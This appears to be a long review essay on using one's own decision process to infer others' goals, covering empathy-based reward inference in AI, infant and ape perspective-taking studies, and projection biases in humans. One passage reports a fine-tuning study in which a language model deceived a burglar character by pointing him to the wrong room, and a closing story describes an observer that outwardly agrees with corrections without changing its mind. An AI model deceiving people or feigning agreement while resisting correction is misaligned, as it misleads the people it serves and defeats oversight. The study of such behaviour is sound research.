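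Keeping the imagined state close to the real one supplies most of that missing information. Turning a red pellet green is a smaller change than removing it and adding an enemy, so the second part of the loss favours the explanation in which the pellet changes colour. But the result depends on δ. When δ is 1, the imagined state is identical to the real one, and the learner attributes its own rewards to the other agent whatever that agent does. When δ is 0, any imagined state that explains the action is acceptable. The result also depends on how the program encodes the state, since the encoding determines which changes count as small. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity depended in a similar way on the choice of programming language.

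The inferred rewards are consistent with this account. The fixed rule, which specifies the correspondence by hand, gave rewards closest to the learner's own 10 points for a pellet. EMOTE, which has to learn the correspondence, also inferred positive rewards for the other agent's pellets, but the size of those rewards varied.

Senadeera and colleagues assumed the analogy held when they evaluated these rewards, because they compared the rewards inferred for the other agent with the *learner's* rewards for the corresponding things. If the other agent had valued its pellets at 3, an estimate of 10 would have looked like a success. They also point out that EMOTE inferred similar rewards in both assistive games, while the earlier method inferred a strong liking for the button in one and a slight dislike in the other. Consistency is desirable, but a learner that attributed its own rewards to everyone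 would also be perfectly consistent.

EMOTE's rewards are therefore unique only given an assumption about how similar the agents are, a choice of δ and an encoding of the state. The researchers chose these rather than inferring them from the other agent's behaviour, though the choices are reasonable for two agents that collect pellets on the same grid.

### What these methods would make of a systematic mistake

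Suppose the other agent wants only red pellets but cannot resist a blue one within two squares, and loses games as a result. The Imagination Network takes the whole state as input, so it can replace nearby blue pellets with the learner's own pellets and distant ones with floor. Given this altered state, the learner would act just as the other agent does. It would conclude that the other agent values blue pellets when they are close, and would try to help by leaving them in the agent's path. This is the same error as supposing that a hyperbolic discounter gets special satisfaction from being paid today.

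EMOTE would do worse with an agent that fled from what it wanted. The network could replace each red pellet with an enemy, and the learner would infer that the agent feared red pellets. In both cases, EMOTE assumes that the other agent pursues its goals as well as the learner would, so it attributes any mistake to different goals. A large difference between the imagined state and the real one may be a sign of a mistake, but it could also mean that the agent has unusual tastes.

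SOM makes the same assumption, but its limited list of goals makes the resulting error easier to detect. If the list contains only three colours, no goal on it corresponds to "blue when it is close". The estimate would probably switch between red and blue during the game, and neither goal would predict the moves well. This poor fit would suggest that something was wrong, but SOM cannot respond by changing its model of the other agent's planner.

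None of the tests included an agent with a systematic bias of this kind. SOM played against agents trained to earn rewards in the same games. EMOTE's partners followed fixed policies from earlier training, which Senadeera and colleagues describe as optimal in the game with two other agents. Empathic DQN's cat and human moved at random, which is not a systematic bias. The experiments therefore show that a learner can recover something about other agents' goals when those agents plan much as it does, which is the easy case for a self-derived prior.

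Senadeera and colleagues write that EMOTE is limited when the other agent's goals differ from the learner's. If those goals are more complex, EMOTE's model of the agent will be crude, because it can describe the goals only in terms of what the learner values. If the learner collects objects and the other agent explores, there may be no analogous features to find. In the 2023 version, they add that the two parts of the loss cannot both reach zero and that each additional agent needs its own Imagination Network.

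### Later variants

The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) classes self-other modelling (SOM) as a way to infer intentions by modelling policies, and treats methods that estimate rewards separately. This classification fits because SOM selects a goal from a list and never estimates a reward for each state.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) comes closer to Empathic DQN. It gives each possible action a score, and lower scores are better:

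G(a) = (1 − λ) · G_self(a) + λ · G_other(a) + G_epistemic(a)

G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs of the agent and its opponent with the signs reversed, and λ is the weight the agent gives to the opponent. Unlike Empathic DQN, the formula uses the opponent's own payoffs instead of assuming that they match the agent's. When the agent also tries to learn about its opponent, G_epistemic rewards actions that would reveal the opponent's λ, which is the weight the opponent gives to the agent. The payoffs are already specified, so the agent infers only a single number in a decision rule.

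In the same paper, an agent's choices do not always reveal how far ahead it plans. When the agent looks several steps ahead, its program divides the total score by the number of steps, which has the same effect as dividing its β by that number. If the agent predicts the same response from the opponent whatever it plans, an agent with a β of 4 that looks four steps ahead makes the same choices as one with a β of 1 that looks one step ahead, so even an observer who knew the payoffs could not tell them apart.

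*Artificial Empathy* (2026) also starts from simulation theory. It aims to detect agents and reconstruct their policies without supervision. Detection matters because the earlier methods skip it. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, tell the robot which object in the room is the cat.

### Do learnt values spread to others by default?

Researchers had to build projection into all of these algorithms. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that projection arises by itself in brains, and perhaps in some artificial agents. A brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal but has to evaluate a vast range of situations, most of which it has never experienced. It therefore learns a *reward model*, which predicts reward from the brain's internal representation of a situation. The representations of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" should be similar,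 so a model that has learned to predict low reward for the first will tend to predict low reward for the second. To avoid this completely, the brain would need separate versions of every concept for itself and for others, which Millidge estimates would take at least twice as much storage and data.

He cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so gives another rat a painful shock, and evidence that people empathise more with more closely related species. Both findings fit his theory, but they also fit the view that evolution gave animals a specific instinct to care about others like themselves, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

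Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that learning would soon remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like one do not automatically like the other, because tasting them teaches the difference. People can likewise learn to distinguish eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, because only eating it fills their own stomach. If a child's reward model at first predicts one unit of pleasure whenever somebody else eats, and each disappointment removes a tenth of the remaining prediction, the prediction falls to about 0.12 after 20 meals and 0.005 after 50. Byrnes accepts that babies may briefly confuse other people's hugs with their own, but he sees no reason for the confusion to last.

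A commenter on Millidge's post had raised the same objection, using chocolate as the example. Someone replied that people often do lose empathy with repeated exposure, and suggested that other brain mechanisms turn the initial signal into shared happiness or schadenfreude before it disappears. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that lasting empathy arises without additional mechanisms, because it would depend heavily on these.

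Bussmann and colleagues' results give Byrnes a little support. A fully selfish robot learned that collisions were bad for itself and could have generalised this to the cat, but it harmed the cat more than the less selfish robots did. The support is weak because the robot had a small network and lacked the rich world model that Millidge's argument requires.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree much less about inference than about motivation. Millidge expects any sufficiently capable model of the world to simulate other minds, whether or not the agent cares about them. Byrnes also thinks people simulate others by default, and that the representations of "me happy" and "Ahmed happy" still overlap in meaning after the shared motivation is gone. An observer needs only the simulation to infer someone's goals, so their disagreement has little bearing on using one's own decision process as a prior.

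In the discussion of his post, Byrnes also describes when it is reasonable to carry a value from one case to another. If I enjoy the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu, I have some reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, but not if I pick up tofu only because I like its taste. An observer can apply the same test to other agents by asking whether what makes a situation good or bad for itself also applies to them. Falling down the stairs would damage most robots and most cats, so a robot can assume it is bad for both, but a wall socket is useful only to the robot.

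In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues deliberately created the kind of similarity that Millidge expects to arise naturally. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B to respond more similarly to prompts about itself and matching prompts about a burglar called Bob. They then told the model that it and Bob both wanted to steal an expensive object, and that Bob had asked where the object was. The model sent Bob to the wrong room 95.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 15.9% of the time afterwards (standard deviation 4.3 points). The effect was weaker in a treasure hunt, where deception fell from 98.4% to 57.8%, and almost absent in an escape room, where it fell from 100% to 94.6%. *Artificial Empathy* describes the approach as driven mainly by intuition and notes that it depends on correctly identifying which internal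 representations concern the self and which concern others.

This self-other overlap fine-tuning does not infer goals. Its prompts state Bob's goal, and the method neither uses behaviour as evidence nor estimates what anyone wants. If the model had to infer Bob's goal and that goal differed from its own, making its representations of itself and Bob more alike could make the difference harder to detect.

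## Experiments on infants, apes and adults who judge others by themselves

Raileanu and colleagues designed a network that could run with another agent's goal in place of its own. People may do something similar naturally. *Simulation theory* (2000), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the theory that we understand others by reusing, in imagination, the mental resources we use to make our own decisions. If the theory is right, everybody has a prior based on their own decision-making and uses it all the time.

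### Simulating a mind or applying a theory of one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith, who wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century. Its modern form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published an article criticising a rival view, the *theory theory*. This view holds that people understand one another by applying general knowledge about minds, most of it unspoken. Gordon describes the core of this knowledge as the principle that beliefs and desires cause intentional action.

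Suppose you want to predict whether a friend who has just given up smoking will accept a cigarette at a party. According to theory theory, you rely on generalisations, such as that alcohol weakens people's resolve. According to simulation theory, you imagine being at the party with a drink in your hand and notice what you feel like doing. You don't need to know anything about how alcohol affects resolve, as long as the imagined party affects you as the real one would affect your friend. That condition is hard to meet, because imagining a drink doesn't reproduce the effects of alcohol.

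Simulation theorists disagree about how much self-knowledge simulation requires. Alvin Goldman holds that you must recognise your own mental states before you can attribute them to someone else, so his version needs the labels that Armstrong found missing from an agent's algorithm. Gordon denies this. In his version, you imagine *being* your friend, and what you decide as him is already your prediction about him. Both versions work only if your friend's planner resembles yours.

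It is hard to design an experiment that separates simulation from theory, because a theory can include facts that people learned from their own case. One approach is to teach people something through experience that they could not have learned from others' behaviour, and see whether it changes how they judge others. Another is to look at mistakes, because someone who applies a theory should go wrong wherever the theory is wrong, while someone who simulates should correctly predict a bias they share with the other person, even if they have never noticed it in themselves.

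### Blindfolds that only look opaque

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment now known as the *goggles test*. An animal learns whether it can see through a pair of goggles, then watches someone else wearing them. The wearer behaves the same way whether or not the goggles are opaque, so the animal could work out what the wearer can see only from its own experience with the goggles.

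Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, ran a version of this test with infants and blindfolds. In their first experiment, 96 one-year-olds played with black cloths for several minutes. For a third of them, the experimenter repeatedly raised an opaque cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy. For another third, the cloth had a window in it, so the toy stayed visible. The rest only played with toys on a cloth that lay flat on the table. The experimenter then pulled an opaque blindfold over her eyes and turned her head towards one of two objects, four times. Each time, infants scored 1 for looking first at the object she had turned towards, −1 for looking first at the other, and 0 for looking at neither.

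The second experiment involved 72 infants aged 18 months, who normally no longer follow a blindfolded adult's gaze. Some played with a trick cloth that looked opaque but was see-through up close.

| Age | Experience with the cloth | Average score, from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Opaque, in front of the eyes | 0.12 |
| 12 months | With a window, in front of the eyes | 0.69 |
| 12 months | Opaque, flat on the table | 0.56 |
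| 18 months | Opaque, in front of the eyes | 0.12 |
| 18 months | Trick cloth, in front of the eyes | 1.04 |
| 18 months | Trick cloth, flat on the table | 0.33 |

The opaque cloth made one-year-olds less likely to follow the blindfolded adult's gaze, and the trick cloth made older infants more likely to follow it. The second result is more interesting because the training misled infants about the adult. She wore an ordinary opaque blindfold, but they acted as if she could see. The differences are modest, though, with the type of experience accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 11% in the second.

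Meltzoff and Brooks consider several explanations. The infants may have attributed their own experience of seeing or not seeing to the adult. They may instead have learned whether the cloth blocks vision. Or they may have learned an abstract relation between viewer, barrier and object that applies to anybody. Meltzoff and Brooks see special merit in this last explanation.

A theory theorist can accept the last two explanations. A child who discovers that a cloth is opaque and then applies a general rule about vision is using herself as evidence, but she doesn't have to imagine being the adult. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* models the experiment by adding a single yes-or-no variable to a probabilistic model of gaze following, which doesn't require simulation either.

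An observer who infers someone's goals by simulation applies their whole planner to that person, including biases they have never noticed, whereas an observer who has learned a fact about a cloth applies only that fact. The blindfold results show that infants use their own experience to judge others, but the infants may be transferring only what they learned about the cloth. In the University of Washington's account of the study, the infants are betting that the adult is like them. It is fairly safe to assume this about whether an adult can see through a cloth, but riskier to assume it about what the adult wants.

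A later experiment with 36 infants aged 18 months extended the test from vision to belief. Half of the infants learned that a blindfold was opaque, and the other half learned that they could see through it. They then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy into the left-hand box of two. A woman watched this and then put on the blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she removed the blindfold and was about to reach for a box, 14 of the 18 infants who had learned that it was opaque looked first towards the side of the left-hand box, as if they expected her to search there. Only 6 of the 18 who had seen through it did so. Infants in this second group had no reason to expect her to reach for either box, since as far as they knew she had seen the puppet take the toy.

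It is unclear how far we can trust the looking measure used here. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original videos from the experiment that introduced the method. Only about half of the children looked ahead to where the actor would reach, so there was no evidence that they predicted her actions. This does not affect Meltzoff and Brooks's results, which rely on gaze following, but it weakens the evidence that infants go on to infer beliefs.

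Adults may not draw this inference spontaneously either. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* found no sign that a blindfolded person's false belief influenced adults' own responses. This may be because the inference took too many steps. Participants had to recognise the blindfold, remember what it was like to wear it, apply that memory to the other person, work out what she could see, and then infer what she believed.

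### The same test with apes and dogs

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave a similar test to 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first saw an experimenter move food and other objects behind a white screen. The screen looked the same to all the apes from a distance, but for about half of them it was see-through at close range. The apes later watched a video in which a man saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes. While the man was behind the screen, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man returned, he reached towards the middle, giving no clue about which box he would choose.

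Apes that had learned the screen was opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object than at the other box. The other apes showed no clear preference. If experience with the screen made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between the groups only about three times in a hundred. But only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box while the man was reaching, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues note that the first group's looking times match a result from one of their earlier studies.

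Kano and colleagues also designed the experiment to answer Heyes's criticism of the version with infants. She had suggested that infants who could see through the blindfold might have found it less distracting and so been more likely to notice the toy's removal. Kano and colleagues checked where the apes looked throughout the video and found no such difference. They could not rule out another explanation, in which an ape learns that the screen blocks lines of sight and expects people to search wherever they last had a clear line of sight to the object. Such an ape would need its own experience to learn about the screen, but it would not need any idea of what seeing is like for the man.

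Earlier tests with chimpanzees gave mixed results. Even after their own experience with the visors, chimpanzees did not beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from a person in an opaque one, or follow that person's gaze more. But when competing for food, they preferred to steal from under a lid that they knew the experimenter could not see through. Chimpanzees may use what they know about barriers only when they have a strong enough reason.

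Dogs did not seem to use their own experience of a barrier to judge whether a person could see through it. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels that looked the same except for colour. One contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. When dogs wanted to see what an experimenter was doing behind the tunnels, 23 of 32 went first to the transparent one, so they had evidently learned which was which. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and in another experiment they did not prefer to steal the treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

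### Sticky mittens and the goals of a reach

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) studied how infants interpret goals in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach out and grasp things, but they can pick up Velcro-covered toys by batting at them in Velcro mittens. The researchers gave 15 infants 200 seconds of practice with the mittens before showing them someone else reaching, and gave another 15 the same practice afterwards.

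The infants watched an actor in a similar mitten reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys. On some trials the actor reached to the same place and took the other toy, and on others she reached to a new place for the original toy. Infants who thought she wanted a particular toy should be more surprised, and so look longer, when she changed toys than when she changed places. Eleven of the 15 infants who had already practised with the mittens looked longer at the change of toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had not. Among those who had practised, the effect correlated at 0.57 with how long they had looked at a toy while touching it in the mittens, but only at 0.18 with how long they had looked at the toys overall.

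This suggests that acting on a goal helps infants to recognise goals in others. However, infants also see their own hands as they move them. Meltzoff and Brooks cite an experiment by Biro and Leslie in which infants watched a Velcro-tipped rod pick up toys, with much the same effect as the mittens. Gerson and Woodward (2013), in *Learning from their own actions*, compared acting and watching directly, with 30 infants in each group, and found that acting had an effect that watching did not.

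van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first one to use the mittens. They find ample support for the claim that the training changes how infants perceive other people's actions, but only weak evidence that it improves the infants' own reaching, and they conclude that the mechanism is unknown. It would be strange if infants came to understand reaching by learning to reach, when the training may not teach them to reach.

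The effect is also narrow. According to Liu (2019), trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same objects as in their training. If they were using a general idea of what it is to want a toy, they should attribute the goal whether or not she wore the mittens.

Infants also know something about reaching before they can do it. *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?* (Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, 2019) describes an experiment in which untrained three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier and make an object light up. When the barrier was gone, they responded differently to an efficient reach than to one that still took the longer path. Van den Berg and Gredebäck report that, across ten such experiments, training made infants more sensitive to efficiency. *Infants rationally infer the goals of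 other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) finds that infants who cannot yet reach treat other people's reaches as goal-directed, but are unsure whether the goal is an object or a place. *Exploring infant action processing* (Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026) concludes from similar evidence that some of our understanding of actions does not depend entirely on our own experience of them.

These findings suggest that a human observer's prior has more than one source. Infants seem to expect others to act efficiently before they have done so themselves, so they can't have derived that expectation from their own reaching. The expectation resembles the assumption of optimal behaviour in IRL. Infants' own experience may add information about which goals are likely, such as that people who reach usually want the toy and not the spot it is standing on.

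*Shifting goals* comes closer to showing that infants use their own planning to interpret others. Researchers trained eight-month-olds to pull a cloth to get a toy sitting on it. Infants who learned to do this deliberately then interpreted another person's pull on a cloth as directed at the toy. Those who were less successful took the cloth to be the person's goal. The infants' skill after the training predicted this difference, but their skill before it did not. An infant who cannot plan two steps ahead therefore seems to mistake another person's means for that person's goal. This is what we would expect if infants interpret others by projecting their own planning, even when it is too simple for the person they are watching.

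Infants don't seem to assume that everybody wants the same things. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes a study of 13-month-olds who repeatedly saw an actor choose one of two objects. They looked longer if the same actor then chose the other object, but not if a different actor did. They had apparently learned what the first actor wanted but didn't expect the second to want the same thing. Both actors were strangers, so the study doesn't show whether infants attribute their *own* preferences to others.

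### How accurate adults are when they project

Researchers can ask adults for a numerical estimate and compare it with the actual figure. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House introduced the false consensus effect in 1977. One of their studies asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

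Dawes's urn argument suggests this gap may be reasonable, since someone who knew only their own choice should estimate that 67% of people would agree if they themselves agreed, and 33% if they refused. To show that people project too much, we need other evidence, such as Krueger and Clement's finding that people give their own answer more weight than somebody else's.

Ross, Greene and House also asked participants to judge the personalities of people who had made each choice. Participants drew stronger conclusions about those whose choice differed from their own. A student who had refused to wear the board could see refusing as the natural response to an embarrassing request, and agreeing as a sign of craving attention. Observers explain choices like their own by the situation and different choices by unusual traits, so they may infer strange goals in people who are simply less embarrassed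 by wearing the board.

Stephen Hoch asked in 1987 how much people *should* project if they want to predict others accurately. Suppose that I have answered a list of survey questions and want to predict a group's average answer to each of them. If I use only my own answers, the best weight to give them is:

w = r · (σ_group / σ_own)

Here r is the correlation, across questions, between my answers and the group's averages. The two σ's are standard deviations, which measure how widely the group's averages and my answers vary from question to question. If r is 0.6 and my answers vary twice as widely as the group's averages, w is 0.3. If my answer to a question is then two points above my usual one, I should predict that the group's average will be 0.6 points above its usual one. If r is negative, I should predict the opposite of what my answers suggest.

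Hoch found that many people would have made better predictions if they had projected *more*. Whether projection is a mistake therefore depends on the group, and people who project equally onto everyone will project too much onto some groups and too little onto others.

The formula assumes that my answers are stable, but some of what people project is temporary. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked visitors to a gym about hikers who were lost without food or water. Visitors who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to think that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. A statistical analysis suggested that visitors first imagined how they would feel in the hikers' place and then attributed that feeling to the hikers. Simulation theory describes the same process, but the study also shows a risk in it, because thirst from the visitors' own exercise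 affected their judgment of the hikers.

People project such states selectively. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth reported in 2012 that cold or thirsty participants attributed more of their own discomfort to a person in a story who shared their political views, but not to one who held opposing views. The participants seem to have used a rough version of q, the probability that somebody belongs to the observer's population, although political views are a poor reason to change an estimate of how cold someone feels in the snow.

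Smokers make a related error about themselves. In 2008, Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues found that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much money they would want in exchange for delaying smoking when they were craving one. They made this error even though they had plenty of experience of craving and were predicting the choices of someone with their own decision process. An observer who has just had a cigarette may therefore underestimate another smoker's temptation even if the two are alike in every lasting respect.

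### Models that treat one's own preferences as a prior

Marie Devaine and Jean Daunizeau modelled these effects computationally in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (2017). They derived how an ideal learner would estimate another person's attitudes to risk, delay and effort, and predicted two apparent biases. The learner should overestimate how similar others are to itself, as in the false consensus effect, and its own attitudes should move towards those of the people it observes, because their choices carry information about how best to choose.

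The researchers measured participants' own attitudes, asked them to guess the choices of computer programs presented as other people, and then measured their attitudes again. Participants tended to assume that others shared their attitudes, and their own attitudes shifted toward those of the people they thought they were observing. This shift complicates the use of one's own attitudes as a prior, because they change during the inference. An impatient observer who studies a patient person may become a little more patient, and will then start from a different prior when judging the next person.

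If people use their own preferences only as a prior, those preferences should matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose I start by estimating that someone is as patient as I am, with a variance of 1, and each choice I observe measures their patience with an error variance of 4. After n choices, my own patience has a weight of 4/(4 + n) in my estimate, which is a half after four choices and a tenth after 36.

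Lucy Tarantola and colleagues found only part of this pattern in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (2017). Their participants learned another person's preferences and did better when those preferences matched their own. In the model the researchers fitted to the results, participants' own preferences acted as a prior that affected learning only temporarily, as a prior should. But participants also kept leaning towards their own favourites when choosing answers, even after learning what the other person liked, which a prior of this kind would not explain.

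Tarantola and her colleagues also found these effects when participants were not learning about a person. The tendency to start from one's own preferences may therefore be a general feature of learning rather than a special method for understanding minds. It could still improve performance when participants had little information.

Joseph Barnby, Nichola Raihani and Peter Dayan tested a similar model on 697 people in *Knowing me, knowing you* (2022). Participants chose how to divide rewards between themselves and a partner, then predicted how somebody else would divide them. Their predictions fitted a Bayesian model whose prior came from their own choices. They predicted similar partners more accurately. They were also less likely to think that a similar partner meant to harm them, much as people in the advertising board study were less charitable about the motives of those who chose differently.

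### Mistakes that people do not foresee in others

Nearly all of these experiments score participants on how well they predict what another agent will see, do or choose. A good score does not show that they separated the agent's goals from its errors. In Devaine and Daunizeau's task, for example, one participant might think that an impatient person values money today more highly, while another might think that the person would rather wait but lacks self-control. Both would make the same guesses and get the same score. The researchers called impatience an attitude and built it into the programs whose choices participants guessed, so participants never had to decide whether it was a want or a mistake.

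A few studies of whether people recognise systematic errors in others also bear on the dispute about simulation. *Folk psychology* (2011) rejects Gordon's and Goldman's arguments and calls simulation theory very implausible on the available evidence. Defenders of simulation have to explain cases such as the shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings and preferred the one on the right. If we predicted their choice by running our own decision process, we should expect them to favour the right, since we would probably do so too, but the result surprises people. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued from cases like this that people must be applying a theory of choice that leaves out position.

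The psychologist Paul Harris, who defends simulation, replied that such failures may come from poor inputs. Reading a sentence about stockings is very different from handling them at the table, so the imagined scene may not trigger the bias. This reply is reasonable, but it makes simulation theory harder to test, because its supporters can blame any wrong prediction on the inputs. It also implies that a self-derived prior may fail even when two people share the same decision process, including its biases, because the person predicting is not in the situation that causes the other's mistake.

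People tend to value an object more once they own it, a bias that economists call the *endowment effect*. In the experiments in *Egocentric empathy gaps between owners and buyers* (2000), Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein found that owners and buyers both overestimated how close the other side's valuation would be to their own, and that this cost them money in a market. They made this error partly because they also mispredicted how much they *themselves* would value the object if they changed roles.

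Suppose a buyer thinks a mug is worth $3 and its owner asks for $7. The buyer thinks he would happily sell such a mug for $3.50, so he concludes that the owner is greedy or especially fond of it. He attributes the difference to the owner's reward function when it comes from her planner. If somebody gave him the mug, he might well ask for $7 himself.

To find out how often people make this error, researchers would have to ask participants what agents with known goals and biases wanted, then compare participants who shared each bias with those who did not. Evans and his co-authors came close when they asked people to explain why the walker ended up at the donut shop, because they had programmed the walker's preferences and its weakness for nearby temptations. They did not report whether participants who gave in to such temptations themselves were better at recognising them.

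## Where an artificial agent's own case misleads it about humans

A buyer who misjudges how much an owner values her mug still shares her biases, and he would discover this if someone gave him the mug. An artificial agent might never act as people do, even in the same situation. If it has perfect recall and no body, and it uses its own planner as a prior for humans, it will tend to mistake people's lapses for what they want.

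### How an artificial planner may differ from a human one

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe imperfect planners by starting with a perfect one and changing one part at a time. The perfect planner works out the value of each situation with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum averages over every situation s′ that might follow action a, weighting each by its probability P. Replacing the maximum with Boltzmann choice makes the planner noisy. Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, makes it shortsighted. Raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them can give the planner an illusion of control. With a power of 2, for example, it treats a 70% chance of success as about 84%.

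If an observer plans perfectly and assumes that everyone else does too, it attributes all of these differences to the reward r. For example, if a man crosses an icy bridge because he overestimates how steady his footing is, the observer concludes that he doesn't much mind falling.

Other differences are harder to write as a change to one term. The table gives an invented example for each of seven dimensions and the conclusion an observer without the human trait would draw.

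| Dimension | What the person does | What the observer thinks the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Forgets the mustard at home and buys another jar | Two jars of mustard |
| Planning depth | Takes a pawn without seeing that this loses the queen three moves later | The pawn more than the queen |
| Time preference | Spends the month's pension contribution on a television | A television more than a comfortable old age |
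| Noise | Presses the wrong button on a drinks machine and gets soup | Soup |
| Attention | Buys the first insurance policy on the page without scrolling down to a cheaper one | To pay more for insurance |
| Bodily drives | Skips a safety check at the end of a twelve-hour hospital shift | Two minutes' rest more than the patient's safety |
| Social motives | Laughs at the manager's joke | More jokes like that one |

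The last two rows are less clear-cut because a tired nurse's wish to sit down is itself a want. We could put it in her reward function or treat it as interference with her planning. An observer that has never been tired may not have rest on its list of possible goals, so it will choose the nearest goal on the list, such as indifference to patients.

An artificial agent can also have limits that humans lack. A chess program that looks only two moves ahead might see a player sacrifice a bishop to win six moves later, and infer that he wanted to lose the bishop. How a particular system differs from humans is an empirical question, and a language model trained on human writing may share some of the human traits in the table.

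### Present bias in numbers

Suppose a person values a later outcome at 1.6 and an immediate one at 1, but when choosing, he halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. He compares 1 with 0.8 and takes the immediate outcome. An artificial agent without this bias would have waited for anything worth more than 1, so if it assumes he decides the same way, it concludes that the later outcome is worth less to him than the immediate one.

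If the later outcome has value v, the person waits only when v/2 is greater than 1, that is, when v is above 2. The observer would wait whenever v is above 1. When v is below 1 or above 2, they would make the same choice, and the observer correctly infers which outcome the person prefers. When v is between 1 and 2, the person does not wait, and the observer wrongly infers that they prefer the earlier outcome.

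More evidence makes this worse. If both choose with Boltzmann noise (β = 10) and the observer starts with even odds on whether v is 0.8 or 1.6, seeing the person take the immediate outcome once lowers its probability that v is 1.6 to about 0.3%. An observer that accounted for the halving would only lower it to about 47%, because a person with this bias usually takes the immediate outcome whichever value is right. If the biased person keeps choosing and the observer can infer any value, its estimate settles on 0.8, half the true value.

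Now suppose the observer has to choose for him. Before it saw anything, its average estimate of v was 1.2, so it would have picked the later outcome and been right. After watching him, it picks the immediate outcome, which leaves him 0.6 worse off each time. Chan and colleagues report the same effect in simulations, where an observer that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. They also found that an observer did better if it modelled the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength.

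They also found that a bias can make a person's wants easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver takes the same path whether or not he likes speed. A shortsighted driver starts to overtake on the right if he likes speed, but merges and stays in his lane if he doesn't, so his path reveals what he wants. An artificial agent without human biases would miss this information if it used its own decision process to model the driver.

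If the agent has the bias and the human does not, the error changes direction. If an agent halves the value of later outcomes and sees someone wait for an outcome worth 1.6 instead of taking one worth 1 now, it will infer that the later outcome is worth more than 2 to that person.

A model of one bias may still allow several behaviours. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of buying a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercising (−16) and getting the benefits (+30), each one step after the last. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A *resolute* agent joins and exercises anyway, a *naïve* one joins and then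 goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees that it would go home, so it never joins.

All three agents want the same things. But an observer without the bias would probably conclude that the naïve one likes owning a membership and that the sophisticated one doesn't think fitness is worth the effort. Even an observer with the right model can't always infer what someone wants. The paper proves that, for nearly any single environment, two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but require different plans from somebody who discounts at a constant rate. (The exception is when the two people discount the first step equally.) An assistant trying to plan more patiently for the hyperbolic discounter might therefore be unable to learn what to plan for from his behaviour in that environment.

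### An alien who trusts the wrong statements

The person who takes the immediate outcome could tell the observer that he wishes he had waited. Whether this helps depends on how much weight the observer gives to such statements. Armstrong addresses this question in a story about an alien called Alice (unrelated to the poker player).

Alice studies humans and notices that what they say differs between public and private, and between when they are emotional and when they are calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their actions match the praise. Some people even write calmly that strong emotion is authentic, which Alice takes as an accidental admission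 of the truth. When somebody points out that people's emotional public statements contradict one another, she replies that their calm private ones do too.

If we calmly explain the agent's mistake to her, we are speaking in the way that she thinks carries no weight. Suppose she is 90% sure of her theory and expects humans to calmly deny it equally often whether it is true or false. Then, by Bayes' rule, she should remain 90% sure however many times we calmly deny it. She may also calmly agree with us, because she regards calm agreement as a mere courtesy, and we could take a long time to realise that she hasn't changed her mind.

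We might then try to correct Alice by making emotional statements in public. But other people will contradict us there, and our outbursts will seem odd because we planned them calmly beforehand. Alice can refine her theory by adding that emotional public statements are insincere when they express calm private opinions. Armstrong points out that this refinement is true, in the sense that our staged outburst is about as sincere as the calm opinion behind it. Her mistake is now harder to fix because she has learned something correct about humans.

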